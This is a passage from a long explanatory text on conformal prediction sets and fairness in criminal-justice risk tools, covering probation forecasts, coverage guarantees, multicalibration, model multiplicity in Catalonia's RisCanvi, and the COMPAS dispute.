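But the guarantee depends on which facts the department records. Two men of 26 with five prior arrests have the same three-predictor profile even if only one of them has a steady job. Coverage could be 99 percent for the employed men and 81 percent for an equal number of unemployed men, and the guarantee would still hold for the profile. If employment were added to the predictors, the same coverage would violate the guarantee. Westen's objection applies here too, because the mathematics takes the list of relevant features as given. Guarantees for broad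 groups have the same weakness. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that equal coverage for women and men can leave large gaps between women and men in the same occupation.

No method can guarantee correct coverage for every profile, as Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. The sets Kuchibhotla and Berk built for the probation data have the marginal guarantee.

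### Building a prediction set

Suppose the trained classifier gives a probationer a probability of 0.43 for no arrest, 0.35 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.22 for a violent arrest. Each outcome gets a score, which is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the less likely outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 0.43 | 0.43 + 0.35 + 0.22 = 1.00 |
| Nonviolent arrest | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.22 = 0.57 |
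| Violent arrest | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The most likely outcome always scores 1. A low score means the outcome would conform poorly to the classifier's prediction, which is where the word "conformal" comes from.

The next step, calibration, sets the score an outcome needs to get onto the list. The analysts already know what happened to the 51,277 people in the test half, so they give each person the score of the outcome that person actually had. In one of Kuchibhotla and Berk's examples, the classifier gave someone a probability of 0.27 for no arrest, 0.54 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.19 for a violent one. The police did not arrest this person, so the score is 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.46.

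The analysts then rank all 51,277 scores from highest to lowest. For 70 percent coverage, they multiply 51,278 by 0.70, round up, and take the 35,895th score. This score, called the calibration quantile, was 0.60 in the probation data. The same calculation for 95 percent coverage gives the 48,715th score, which was 0.26.

A new person's prediction set contains every outcome that scores at least as high as the threshold. At 70 percent coverage, the hypothetical probationer's set contains only "no arrest", because "nonviolent arrest" scores 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.60. At 95 percent, the set also contains "nonviolent arrest", but not "violent arrest", which scores 0.22. Lowering the threshold can add outcomes but never removes them, so the sets are nested, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

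This is easier to see with nine past cases than with 51,277. Suppose a tenth person is exchangeable with the other nine, meaning that the order of the cases does not matter. Ignoring ties, this person's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has a 7 in 10 chance of being in the top seven, which means that it is at least as high as the seventh-highest of the nine old scores. Setting the threshold at that old score gives 70 percent coverage. The total is 51,278 rather than 51,277 because the new person also takes a place in the ranking.

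The marginal guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. A poor classifier gives low scores to many outcomes that actually happened, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger.

The hypothetical probationer also shows how far the marginal guarantee can be from the conditional one. If the three probabilities are accurate, a list containing only "no arrest" will be right for 43 percent of people with this profile, although the officer's sheet gives 70. Adding "nonviolent arrest" would raise coverage to 78 percent, and no list gives exactly 70. If everyone's list were long enough to reach 70 percent, average coverage would exceed 70, so calibration shortens the lists until the profiles below the target offset those above it. Kuchibhotla and Berk write that conditional coverage is achievable when the sample is large enough. That seems too optimistic for this algorithm and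 three outcomes, because more data would not remove the jump from 43 to 78.

The classifier's probabilities were inaccurate. It forecasts the most likely of three outcomes, which must have a probability of at least one third. If the probabilities had been accurate, at least 33 percent of its forecasts of violence would have come true, but only 31 percent did. The likely cause is the training weights, which raise the estimated chance of a violent arrest. Calibration protects average coverage from this distortion, but not coverage for each profile.

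### How long the lists become

Officials choose the coverage, and higher coverage requires longer lists. Kuchibhotla and Berk counted the outcomes in each test set, grouping people by the outcome that the classifier considered most likely:

| Most likely outcome | One outcome at 70% coverage | Two | Three | One outcome at 95% coverage | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.8% | 20.2% |
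| Nonviolent arrest | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0% | 0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Violent arrest | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |

At 70 percent coverage, about three-quarters of all probationers had a set with a single outcome. At 95 percent, none did, and nearly a third had a set with all three outcomes. Such a set always includes the actual outcome but doesn't help the officer predict it. Kuchibhotla and Berk leave the choice of coverage to the users of the forecasts. Users who see nonviolent crime mainly as a nuisance might accept lower coverage in exchange for smaller sets.

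Together with the confusion table, these figures show that a gap like the invented one between 95 and 70 percent occurs in real data. In the sets with 70 percent coverage, when the classifier ranked no arrest as most likely, that outcome alone was right 81 percent of the time, so coverage for this group was at least 81 percent. When it ranked a violent arrest as most likely, that outcome was right 31 percent of the time, and about 38 percent of the sets also listed a second outcome. Even if the second outcome had been right in every one of those sets, coverage could not have reached 69 percent, and it was probably well below that. If the department had printed "70 percent" on every sheet, it would have understated coverage for the people with the mildest forecasts and overstated it for those with the harshest.

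### Calibrating separately by forecast

Kuchibhotla and Berk propose a remedy they call the localized version. The analysts group the test cases by forecast, as in the columns of the confusion table, and repeat the calibration within each group. This gives three thresholds instead of one. At 70 percent coverage, the thresholds were 0.99 for a forecast of no arrest, 0.58 for a forecast of a nonviolent arrest and 0.32 for a forecast of a violent arrest. A new person's forecast determines which threshold applies.

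| Most likely outcome | One outcome at 70% coverage | Two | Three | One outcome at 95% coverage | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0% | 0% | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Violent arrest | 0% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 72.6% |

Coverage now holds for each of the three forecasts. "No arrest" can be the only outcome in the set for everyone who receives that forecast, because it was already right 81 percent of the time. No one's set can contain "violent arrest" alone, even at 70 percent coverage. Kuchibhotla and Berk describe the one-threshold method as arguably superior for these people, since its sets are shorter. For a probationer facing home detention, the longer set seems preferable, because the shorter one implied more certainty than the data could support.

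Calibrating within groups is a general technique called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the groups can depend on people's features, their outcomes or both. Grouping by forecast gives a much weaker guarantee than one that holds for every profile. All 26-year-old men with identical records fall into the same group, but so do thousands of other people, and coverage for these men could be well below the group's average.

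Grouping by actual outcome may be more useful to a court. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler (2024) tried this in the blog post *conformal sets and setting recall*, using data from a federal recidivism forecasting competition. Jurisdictions could cap the false positive rate, for example by requiring that judges hold before trial no more than 5 percent of the defendants who would not reoffend. Wheeler did not find sets containing both outcomes helpful. When he sought 95 percent coverage both for people who were rearrested and for people who were not, everyone with a predicted risk between 19 and 43 percent got such a set.

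### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a conditional guarantee of 90 percent describes how often the same set would be right over many uses, so it applies to an individual only as someone with a given profile. One 26-year-old man with five prior arrests may have a sick child and a new job, and another may be planning a robbery. Both get the set C(26, male, 5), and the guarantee holds if that set is right for about 90 in 100 such men. Kuchibhotla and Berk say that the guarantee provides nothing specific about a single offender.

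Coverage also counts all misses alike. Suppose forecasts for 100 young men and 100 older women each have 90 percent coverage. The ten misses among the men could all be forecasts that listed only arrests for people who were never arrested, while the ten among the women could all be forecasts that listed only "no arrest" for people who were. The forecasts would be equally trustworthy by this measure, but the men would bear all of the needless supervision.

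Equal coverage does not make the lists equally long, either, and their length can affect how much they help. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran randomized trials in which 600 people guessed someone's occupation from a photo, an occupation from a short biography, or an emotion from a recording. Some had no help, and others saw prediction sets. In the photo task, calibrating separately by age group cut the largest gap in coverage from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. But it widened the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 occupations to 3.16, because groups for which the model was less accurate required longer lists.

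The benefits were also less equal with equal coverage. Compared with no help, the odds of a correct answer with ordinary sets were 34 percent higher for photos of younger people and 8 percent higher for photos of older people. With equal coverage, they were 37 percent higher for younger people and 9 percent lower for older people. The figures for older people could be due to chance, but the gap between groups widened in all three tasks. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they replaced the participants with language models and added a task about income. They recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage.

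These results probably don't carry over directly to probation. A participant who sees a photo can often work out the answer, and a short list makes that easier, whereas an officer cannot tell from a case file whether someone will be arrested next year. List lengths also can't differ as much with three outcomes as with twenty occupations. Romano and colleagues' more basic reply is that unequal lengths show how much better the model works for some groups, and officials should know this so that they can collect better data. Shortening the lists for the group that is harder to predict would hide that difference.

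Longer lists, though, leave more to officers' discretion. An officer who sees "no arrest, nonviolent arrest or violent arrest" still has to choose a level of supervision, and the guarantee covers only the forecast, not that choice. For people with the same profile and the same list, one officer may choose the kiosk and another GPS monitoring. If some kinds of offenders get long lists more often, they are more exposed to the differences between officials that formulas were supposed to reduce.

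The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Kuchibhotla and Berk argue that their data meet this condition, because many judges decided the cases separately and neither law nor procedure changed in a major way during the period. But they divided the data at random, so the people in both halves began probation in the same years. The test could not show whether coverage would hold for people who began probation later.

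There is reason to doubt that the guarantee would hold for a later generation. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, trained models on Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest in early adulthood. The models were well calibrated for that generation. For people born in the mid-1990s, however, one model overstated the chance of arrest by about 89 percent and a fuller one by 56 percent, and both did so in every racial group. The study covered a general sample of young people rather than probationers and did not use prediction sets, but it shows how quickly the link between predictors and arrests can change.

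A severe mismatch between datasets can sharply reduce coverage, as a medical example shows. Four of the five kidney-disease models in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) met a 90 percent coverage target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage was below 30 percent for all five on patients from a different one.

Wheeler retrains his own models regularly, for example once a month, and does not expect such drift to be a serious problem in practice. Retraining helps less when the outcome takes two years to observe, because a probation department that retrained its model every month would still be using data on people who began their sentences at least two years earlier.

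## How far the guarantee can be kept

Even if future offenders resembled past ones perfectly, no method could give a useful guarantee for every possible profile without assumptions about the data. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes three goals for a prediction set that no method can meet at once: making no assumptions about the process behind the data, working with a limited number of past cases, and having the right coverage for each profile. Ordinary conformal prediction gives up coverage for each profile and provides only the marginal guarantee.

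### Why no method can cover every profile

Vovk (2012), who pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s, states the theorem for forecasts with a few possible outcomes in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. He adapted it from a result by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a method has 95 percent coverage for every profile, whatever the true pattern of reoffending. Then for almost every profile x that has zero probability of turning up exactly,

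P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 0.95 for every outcome y

Here y can be any outcome, even one that almost never happens to such people. With three possible outcomes, the sets must list at least 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 outcomes on average, so an officer would nearly always see "no arrest, nonviolent arrest or violent arrest".

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof, which an invented example can illustrate. A department in one city records ages so exactly that no two people ever have the same profile. A new man of 26 arrives. A second city is identical to the first except that everyone with exactly this man's profile goes on to commit a violent crime, and the police always arrest them for it. Nobody in the past cases has that profile, so the two cities' records look the same, and a method that learns from records must treat the man the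 same way in both. It must list "violent arrest" for him at least 95 percent of the time in the second city, and therefore also in the first, even if men like him are almost never violent there. The same argument works for the other two outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the resulting sets are, on average, no more informative than sets chosen by flipping a biased coin, which include every outcome 95 percent of the time and none the other 5 percent.

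The theorem applies when a predictor is continuous, like exact age or exact time since the last arrest, but not to a profile that many people share. If a county's files cover 4,000 men aged 24 with two prior arrests, analysts can calibrate on those men alone. Most of the predictors in Kuchibhotla and Berk's probation data are counts, and if the department rounds ages and intervals to whole years, the theorem does not strictly apply there either. But a man whose combination of 17 values appears nowhere else in the files presents much the same difficulty, because analysts have no matching cases to calibrate on.

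Assumptions can fill the gap. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook range for a linear regression has correct coverage for every profile if the outcome is a weighted sum of the predictors plus bell-shaped noise with a constant spread. Other people's cases then provide information about a profile that nobody has had before. But the guarantee depends on the assumption being true. A developer could assume that a pending charge matters as much at 60 as at 22 and announce a guarantee for older women, but the guarantee would fail if the charge mattered less for them.

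### Settling for large groups

A department might not need a guarantee for every profile if it had one for every sizable group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) studied this weaker target in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Suppose officials want 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the caseload. A crude way to get it is to require 99.5 percent coverage overall. About five of every 1,000 people would then have a wrong set, and even if all five were in the same group of 100, coverage in that group would still be 95 percent.

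Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous predictors, no method can do essentially better than this crude one. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every group. When each person has a unique profile, one group consists of everyone whose set was wrong, plus enough others to make up a tenth of the caseload. If 50 sets in 1,000 were wrong, coverage in that group of 100 would be 50 percent. In the probation data, nearly a third of people already had all three outcomes listed at 95 percent coverage, so officers would learn very little from the lists at 99.5 percent.

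Nobody needs a guarantee for a group as contrived as that, so Barber and colleagues limited the groups, for example to those made up of everyone within some distance of a given person. They measure how flexible a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of people that the groups can divide up in every possible way. Useful sets are possible if the VC dimension is low enough for the number of past cases; otherwise only the crude solution remains. The VC dimension of distance-based groups is one more than the number of predictors, so it is 18 in the probation data. Their result requires it to be below some constant times δn/(log n)², where δ is the smallest group's share of the caseload and n is the number of calibration cases. With δ = 0.1 and n = 51,277, that expression is about 44. Since they don't specify the constant, this only suggests that the department may have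 enough data. The department would also need a measure of distance between offenders, which Dwork and colleagues found hard to justify.

### Nineteen cases per profile

When many people share each profile, analysts could calibrate every profile separately, but the calibration rule requires a minimum number of cases in each. For 95 percent coverage, the minimum is 19. With 19 cases, 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the 19th-highest score, which is the lowest. With 18 cases, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th score, so the prediction set must list every outcome. The minimum is nine cases for 90 percent coverage and three for 70 percent.

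Nineteen cases is a bare minimum. The guarantee averages over all the samples of 19 that the department might have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives a threshold that is too high. By Vovk's formula, the chance that true coverage is below 90 percent can be as high as 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. With all 51,277 cases in a single pool, overall coverage has at least a 99 percent chance of being 94.3 percent or higher.

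If each of the 17 predictors in the probation data had only two values, there would be 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible profiles, and the real predictors have many more values. Even with two values each, the 51,277 calibration cases could provide 19 cases each for at most 2,698 profiles, or 2 percent. Covering every profile would take about 2.5 million cases, spread evenly. People cluster in common profiles, so separate calibration might work for a substantial share of the caseload. It would fail for people with unusual profiles, whom the marginal guarantee also protects least.

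### Guarantees for chosen groups

One response is to assume that similar profiles have similar outcomes, calibrate on a neighborhood of similar past cases, and shrink the neighborhood as cases accumulate. Lei and Wasserman took this kind of approach in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Their sets have the marginal guarantee for any number of cases, and coverage for individual profiles approaches the target as the number grows. In this sense, Kuchibhotla and Berk can call conditional coverage achievable in large samples. But Gibbs and colleagues describe such guarantees as weak because coverage improves slowly, and a department can't tell from a result about unlimited data how close it is with the data it has. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the results for limited data as mathematically less satisfying but possibly very promising in practice.

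A more practical response is to name the groups that matter. This is the equalized coverage of Romano and colleagues:

P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α for every group a

A is the person's group, such as race or sex. Analysts can train one model on everybody, so that small groups benefit from larger groups' data, and then calibrate it separately within each group.

As an alternative to equalized coverage, *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) compares coverage between members of different groups who had the same outcome. The two standards generally conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, the prediction sets are right for 95 percent of people who are not rearrested and 80 percent of those who are. Coverage is then equal for people with the same outcome, but if 20 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other are rearrested, overall coverage is 92 percent in the first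 group and 86 percent in the second.

Groups also overlap. A 22-year-old woman with a firearms charge belongs to at least three groups that a court might care about, and separate calibration works only if each person is in exactly one. Splitting the caseload into every combination of groups again leaves too few cases in each. Barber and colleagues instead calibrate within each group and give each person the most cautious threshold among their groups. Gibbs and colleagues object that this can make the sets far larger than necessary and can be impractical to compute.

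Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles overlapping groups by repeated correction. It applies to probabilities rather than prediction sets, and requires a forecast of 30 percent to be about right within every listed group. The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the groups and choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. For each group and each forecast value, compare the forecast with the share of those people who had the outcome.
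3. Where the gap exceeds the tolerance, move those people's forecasts to the observed share.
4. Check all the groups again, since correcting one can disturb another, and stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose the police rearrested only 20 percent of the women with a 30 percent forecast. The analysts lower those women's forecasts to 20 percent. Some of the women are under 25, so the forecasts for people under 25 may now need correcting. The corrections must eventually stop, because each one lowers the average squared error (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a rearrest and 0 for none). Closing a gap of 10 points lowers the error for those people by 0.1² = 0.01. If they are 5 percent of the caseload, the overall error falls by 0.0005. The error can't start above 1 or end below 0, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections of that size. The analysts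 must skip combinations of group and forecast with too few people, or they will be correcting for chance.

Gibbs and colleagues do something similar for prediction sets. They start from the fact that exact coverage for every profile is the same thing as

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f

The function f gives each profile a weight, the term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over everyone. If f gives everybody a weight of 1, the equation is the marginal guarantee. If f gives women a weight of 1 and men a weight of 0, the equation requires correct coverage for women. The equation cannot be guaranteed for every possible f, so users choose a list of weights they care about.

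The method fits a threshold adjustment for each group on a list. The general threshold might be 0.60, with 0.10 off for people under 25 and 0.05 off for women. A young woman's threshold would then be 0.45, so an outcome that scores 0.57 would be in her prediction set but not in an older man's. With G groups, coverage in each one is at least the target and exceeds it by at most G/((n + 1) × the group's share of the population). With 100 groups and 51,277 cases, coverage is between 95 and 97 percent for a group with a tenth of the population. For a group with a hundredth of the population, the upper limit is above 100 percent, so its prediction sets could be much larger than necessary.

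The guarantee applies to the groups on the list but not to their intersections. Suppose a caseload has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and coverage is 80 percent for young women and older men and 100 percent for the other two groups. Coverage is then 90 percent for women, for men, for young people and for older people, but one in five young women and one in five older men get a wrong set.

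Weights also protect against some changes in the caseload. If the share of people under 25 doubles, coverage holds as long as people with a given profile behave as before. Weights would not have helped with the later generation of Chicagoans whom Montana and colleagues studied, because arrest rates had fallen among people with the same profile.

Lee and Ren (2025) take another route in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. They treat the miss rate as something that varies from profile to profile, and limit its overall size in a way that counts high rates more heavily. With k = 2, the limit is

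√(E[m(X)²]) ≤ α

where m(X) is the miss rate for profile X. In the hypothetical caseload of 1,000 people, the miss rate was 5 percent for 800 people and 30 percent for 200, or 10 percent on average. The square root of the average squared rate is 14 percent, which breaks a limit of 10 percent. If everyone had a miss rate of 10 percent, it would be exactly 10. Lee and Ren can guarantee the limit with a finite number of cases and no assumptions about the data, but only for miss rates that they first average in some way, for example over people with similar profiles. They tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, a shellfish, and have not shown how it would perform on arrest records.

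A department can also measure the variation it can't remove, using free software from Braun and colleagues. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses two classical inequalities to calculate the largest share of people who could have poor coverage. If the average miss rate is 10 percent, at most a third of people can have a rate of 30 percent or more. Knowing how much the rates vary gives a tighter limit. In the caseload of 1,000, that limit is one-fifth, which is exactly the share who had a rate of 30 percent.

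### Equal coverage and unequal help

Equalized coverage is the simplest of these guarantees to adopt, but it made the benefits of prediction sets less equal in the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The researchers compared how much each kind of set raised the odds of a correct answer for the group it helped most and the group it helped least. A ratio of 1 means equal help:

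| Task | Ordinary sets | Equal coverage | Fixed average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Occupation from a biography | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Emotion from a recording | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

For recordings, ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34 percent for female speakers and 36 percent for male speakers. Sets with equal coverage raised the odds by 43 percent for female speakers and 12 percent for male speakers, although the 12 percent increase could be due to chance.

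Cresswell and colleagues attribute the pattern to list length. Equalizing coverage lengthens the lists for the group that is harder to predict and shortens them for the easier group. People do best with short lists, especially single-answer ones, so the easier group gains more. Across the trials, unequal help was associated with unequal list lengths, not with unequal coverage.

The sets in the last column test this explanation. They are built to have a chosen average length over all cases, with no coverage guarantee. They did well with photos and recordings. But in the biography task the ratio was 1.34, about as bad as with equal coverage, even though women's and men's lists differed in average length by only 0.01 occupations. Equal lengths therefore don't ensure equal help either.

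Kuchibhotla and Berk's localized version has a similar effect, since it shortened the lists for people with a forecast of no arrest and lengthened them for people with a forecast of violence. If officers resemble the trial participants, they will get the least help with the people who face the harshest supervision.

### One man in several groups

All of these guarantees take the list of predictors as given. Adding or dropping a predictor moves a person into a different group, which may have a very different rate of rearrest. Consider an invented man of 26 who has five prior arrests and a job, whom the police first arrested at 15 and now charge with a firearms offense:

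| Predictors in use | Past cases with his values | Rearrested | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and prior arrests | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| The same, plus employment | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| The same, plus arrest before 16 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| The same, plus firearms charge | 8 | 2 | 25% |

Each forecast is the true rearrest rate in its group of past cases. A judge might release a man whose forecast is 30 percent but not the same man if his forecast is 60 percent. Dropping employment raises the forecast for men with jobs from 30 percent back to 50, and lowers it from 63 percent to 50 for the 600 men without jobs, 380 of whom the police rearrested. The federal parole authorities made this kind of change when they took school, work and family out of the Salient Factor Score.

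Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach's well-known rule, proposed in 1949, is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. In the example, that is probably the group of 50, since eight cases are too few. But the choice then depends on how many records a jurisdiction has. A small county might have to use the group of 1,000 men and forecast 50 percent, while a state with millions of records could use the narrowest group. The rule also doesn't determine which group to use when two are equally narrow and there are no data on people who belong to both. A county might know the rate for men with jobs and the rate for men with firearms charges, but have no past cases of employed men with such charges.

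A conditional guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Two departments with different predictors could both keep it and still give this man different sets.

Technical choices can matter more than which predictors are left out. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, built 900 versions of a model that forecasts whether German job seekers will be out of work for more than a year, and calibrated each version to 90 percent coverage. The type of model accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the average length of the list of possible outcomes, and whether the analysts had put the numbers on a common scale accounted for 19 percent. Leaving out sex, nationality or age accounted for less than 1 percent on its own. That small effect on the average could hide large changes for individuals, which the study did not measure.

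Coverage for small groups varied widely between versions. Median coverage was 92.7 percent for non-German men, 88.6 percent for non-German women and 91.1 percent for the two groups together, so an auditor who checked only nationality would have missed the shortfall among women.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when developers agree on the predictors, many formulas can be about equally accurate but give some people different forecasts. Singh and Castillo (2026) measured this in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, with data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 predictors to forecast whether a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition of reoffending into a computer program and used it to determine the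 outcomes of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019.

They then built simple point scores like the PSA's and required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score. Starting from the best formulas they found, they searched for others whose error rate in the training data was at most 1 percentage point higher and whose errors were similarly balanced across age, sex and nationality. This gave them 78 formulas, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

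The formulas weighted the predictors quite differently, but two picked at random still agreed about a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. For the rest, roughly 560 people, the forecast depended on which formula the developers happened to choose. Most of these people had scores near the cut-off.

Agreement could have been much lower. Three tools that are each wrong about a different third of the caseload are equally accurate, but any two of them agree on only a third of the cases. Singh and Castillo derived the lowest possible agreement for any number of models, and for 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time it is 55 percent. The real formulas agreed more often because they were mostly wrong about the same people. Earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest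 that their extra requirements left fewer formulas to choose from, so tools without those requirements may be more arbitrary than theirs.

Conformal prediction would not remove this arbitrariness. If analysts calibrated each of the 78 formulas to 90 percent coverage, the marginal guarantee would hold for every formula, but the formulas would still give the same prisoner different prediction sets.

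Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the formulas assigns. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favor. Prisoners usually can't see the formula, so they have no way of showing that an equally good one would have scored them lower. The policy gives them automatically what a successful appeal would have won. It is also consistent, since two people with identical records get the same score, and officials can trace each score to a single formula. The results for the 2019 releases were:

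| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| A single new formula (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk among the 78 formulas | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi's accuracy is misleading because it predicts that almost nobody will return to prison, and so misses most of those who do. Compared with a single new formula, the lowest-risk policy would have produced about 200 fewer false alarms but missed nearly 80 more people who returned to prison. Whether that is better depends on how officials weigh a missed return against a false alarm.

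The gain in accuracy may come less from resolving disagreement than from correcting a bias in the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could train only on people who had already returned to prison, because nobody could yet know who would stay out for five years. So about 55 percent of people in the training data had returned, compared with 29 percent of those released in 2019. Formulas trained on such data will tend to overstate risk, and taking the lowest score partly offsets this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this but reply that any tool trained on recent releases has the same gap in its data.

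The policy also makes leniency depend on how many acceptable formulas the developers find. Adding a formula to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a team that found 500 acceptable formulas would label fewer people high risk than a team that stopped at 78. A higher cut-off on a single formula might have corrected the overstatement just as well, but the forecasts for people near the new cut-off would still depend on which formula the developers had picked.

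## Equal error rates for racial groups

When Singh and Castillo searched for equally good formulas, they accepted only those whose errors were similarly balanced across age, sex and nationality. Many critics of American risk assessment tools want the same kind of balance across race. They consider a tool unfair if people who do not reoffend are more likely to be wrongly labeled "high risk" in one racial group than in another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain the appeal of this view. If two people in different groups go on to behave alike, a tool should treat them alike, and people who do not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores. On this view, offenders are similarly situated if they later behave the same way, even if their records differ. Officials don't know how offenders will behave when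 they make their decisions, so they can check for this kind of equality only afterward, across many cases.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known accusation of this kind is *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016), a report on the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. It opens with two arrests. An 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanors picked up a child's unlocked bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old White man who had already served five years for armed robbery shoplifted $86 worth of tools, and he received a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

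The contrast may have had more to do with age than with race. In the journalists' own analysis, age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score when other recorded factors were held equal.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong. They then checked for new offenses within two years, not counting traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings.

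COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists counted both medium and high as a forecast of reoffending, because the company's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. For the Black and White defendants with enough follow-up, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
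| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely to have a low score. When the journalists counted only a high score as a forecast of reoffending, the false positive rate for Black defendants rose to three times the rate for White defendants. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. COMPAS does not use race as a predictor, so the remaining gap presumably came from factors correlated with race that the regression left out.

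Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, responded with a 37-page critique, arguing that ProPublica had neglected the base rate and should have asked what share of the people with a given label went on to reoffend. By that measure the two groups were close, at 63 and 59 percent in ProPublica's own table. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found an even closer match for individual scores. Among defendants who scored 7, for example, 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of White defendants reoffended. A judge therefore had no statistical reason to interpret a 7 differently depending on the defendant's race.

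ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flagged. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants, so a flag was weaker evidence about a Black defendant. The response concludes from this that a flagged White defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, but its own table shows the opposite. The conclusion does not follow because the likelihood ratio measures how far a flag should move an earlier estimate, which was higher for Black defendants. Their odds of reoffending before the score was considered were 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70 to 1, or a 63 percent chance. For White defendants, the earlier odds were 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45 to 1, or 59 percent.

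ProPublica included people without a new offense only if it had two full years of records on them, but included reoffenders even if it had less. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this mistake raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, and adding reoffenders doesn't alter the share of them the tool missed. But it inflated the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffended. If the error rates stay the same, correcting the base rate lowers that share from 61 to about 52 percent. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but COMPAS looks less reliable for everyone.

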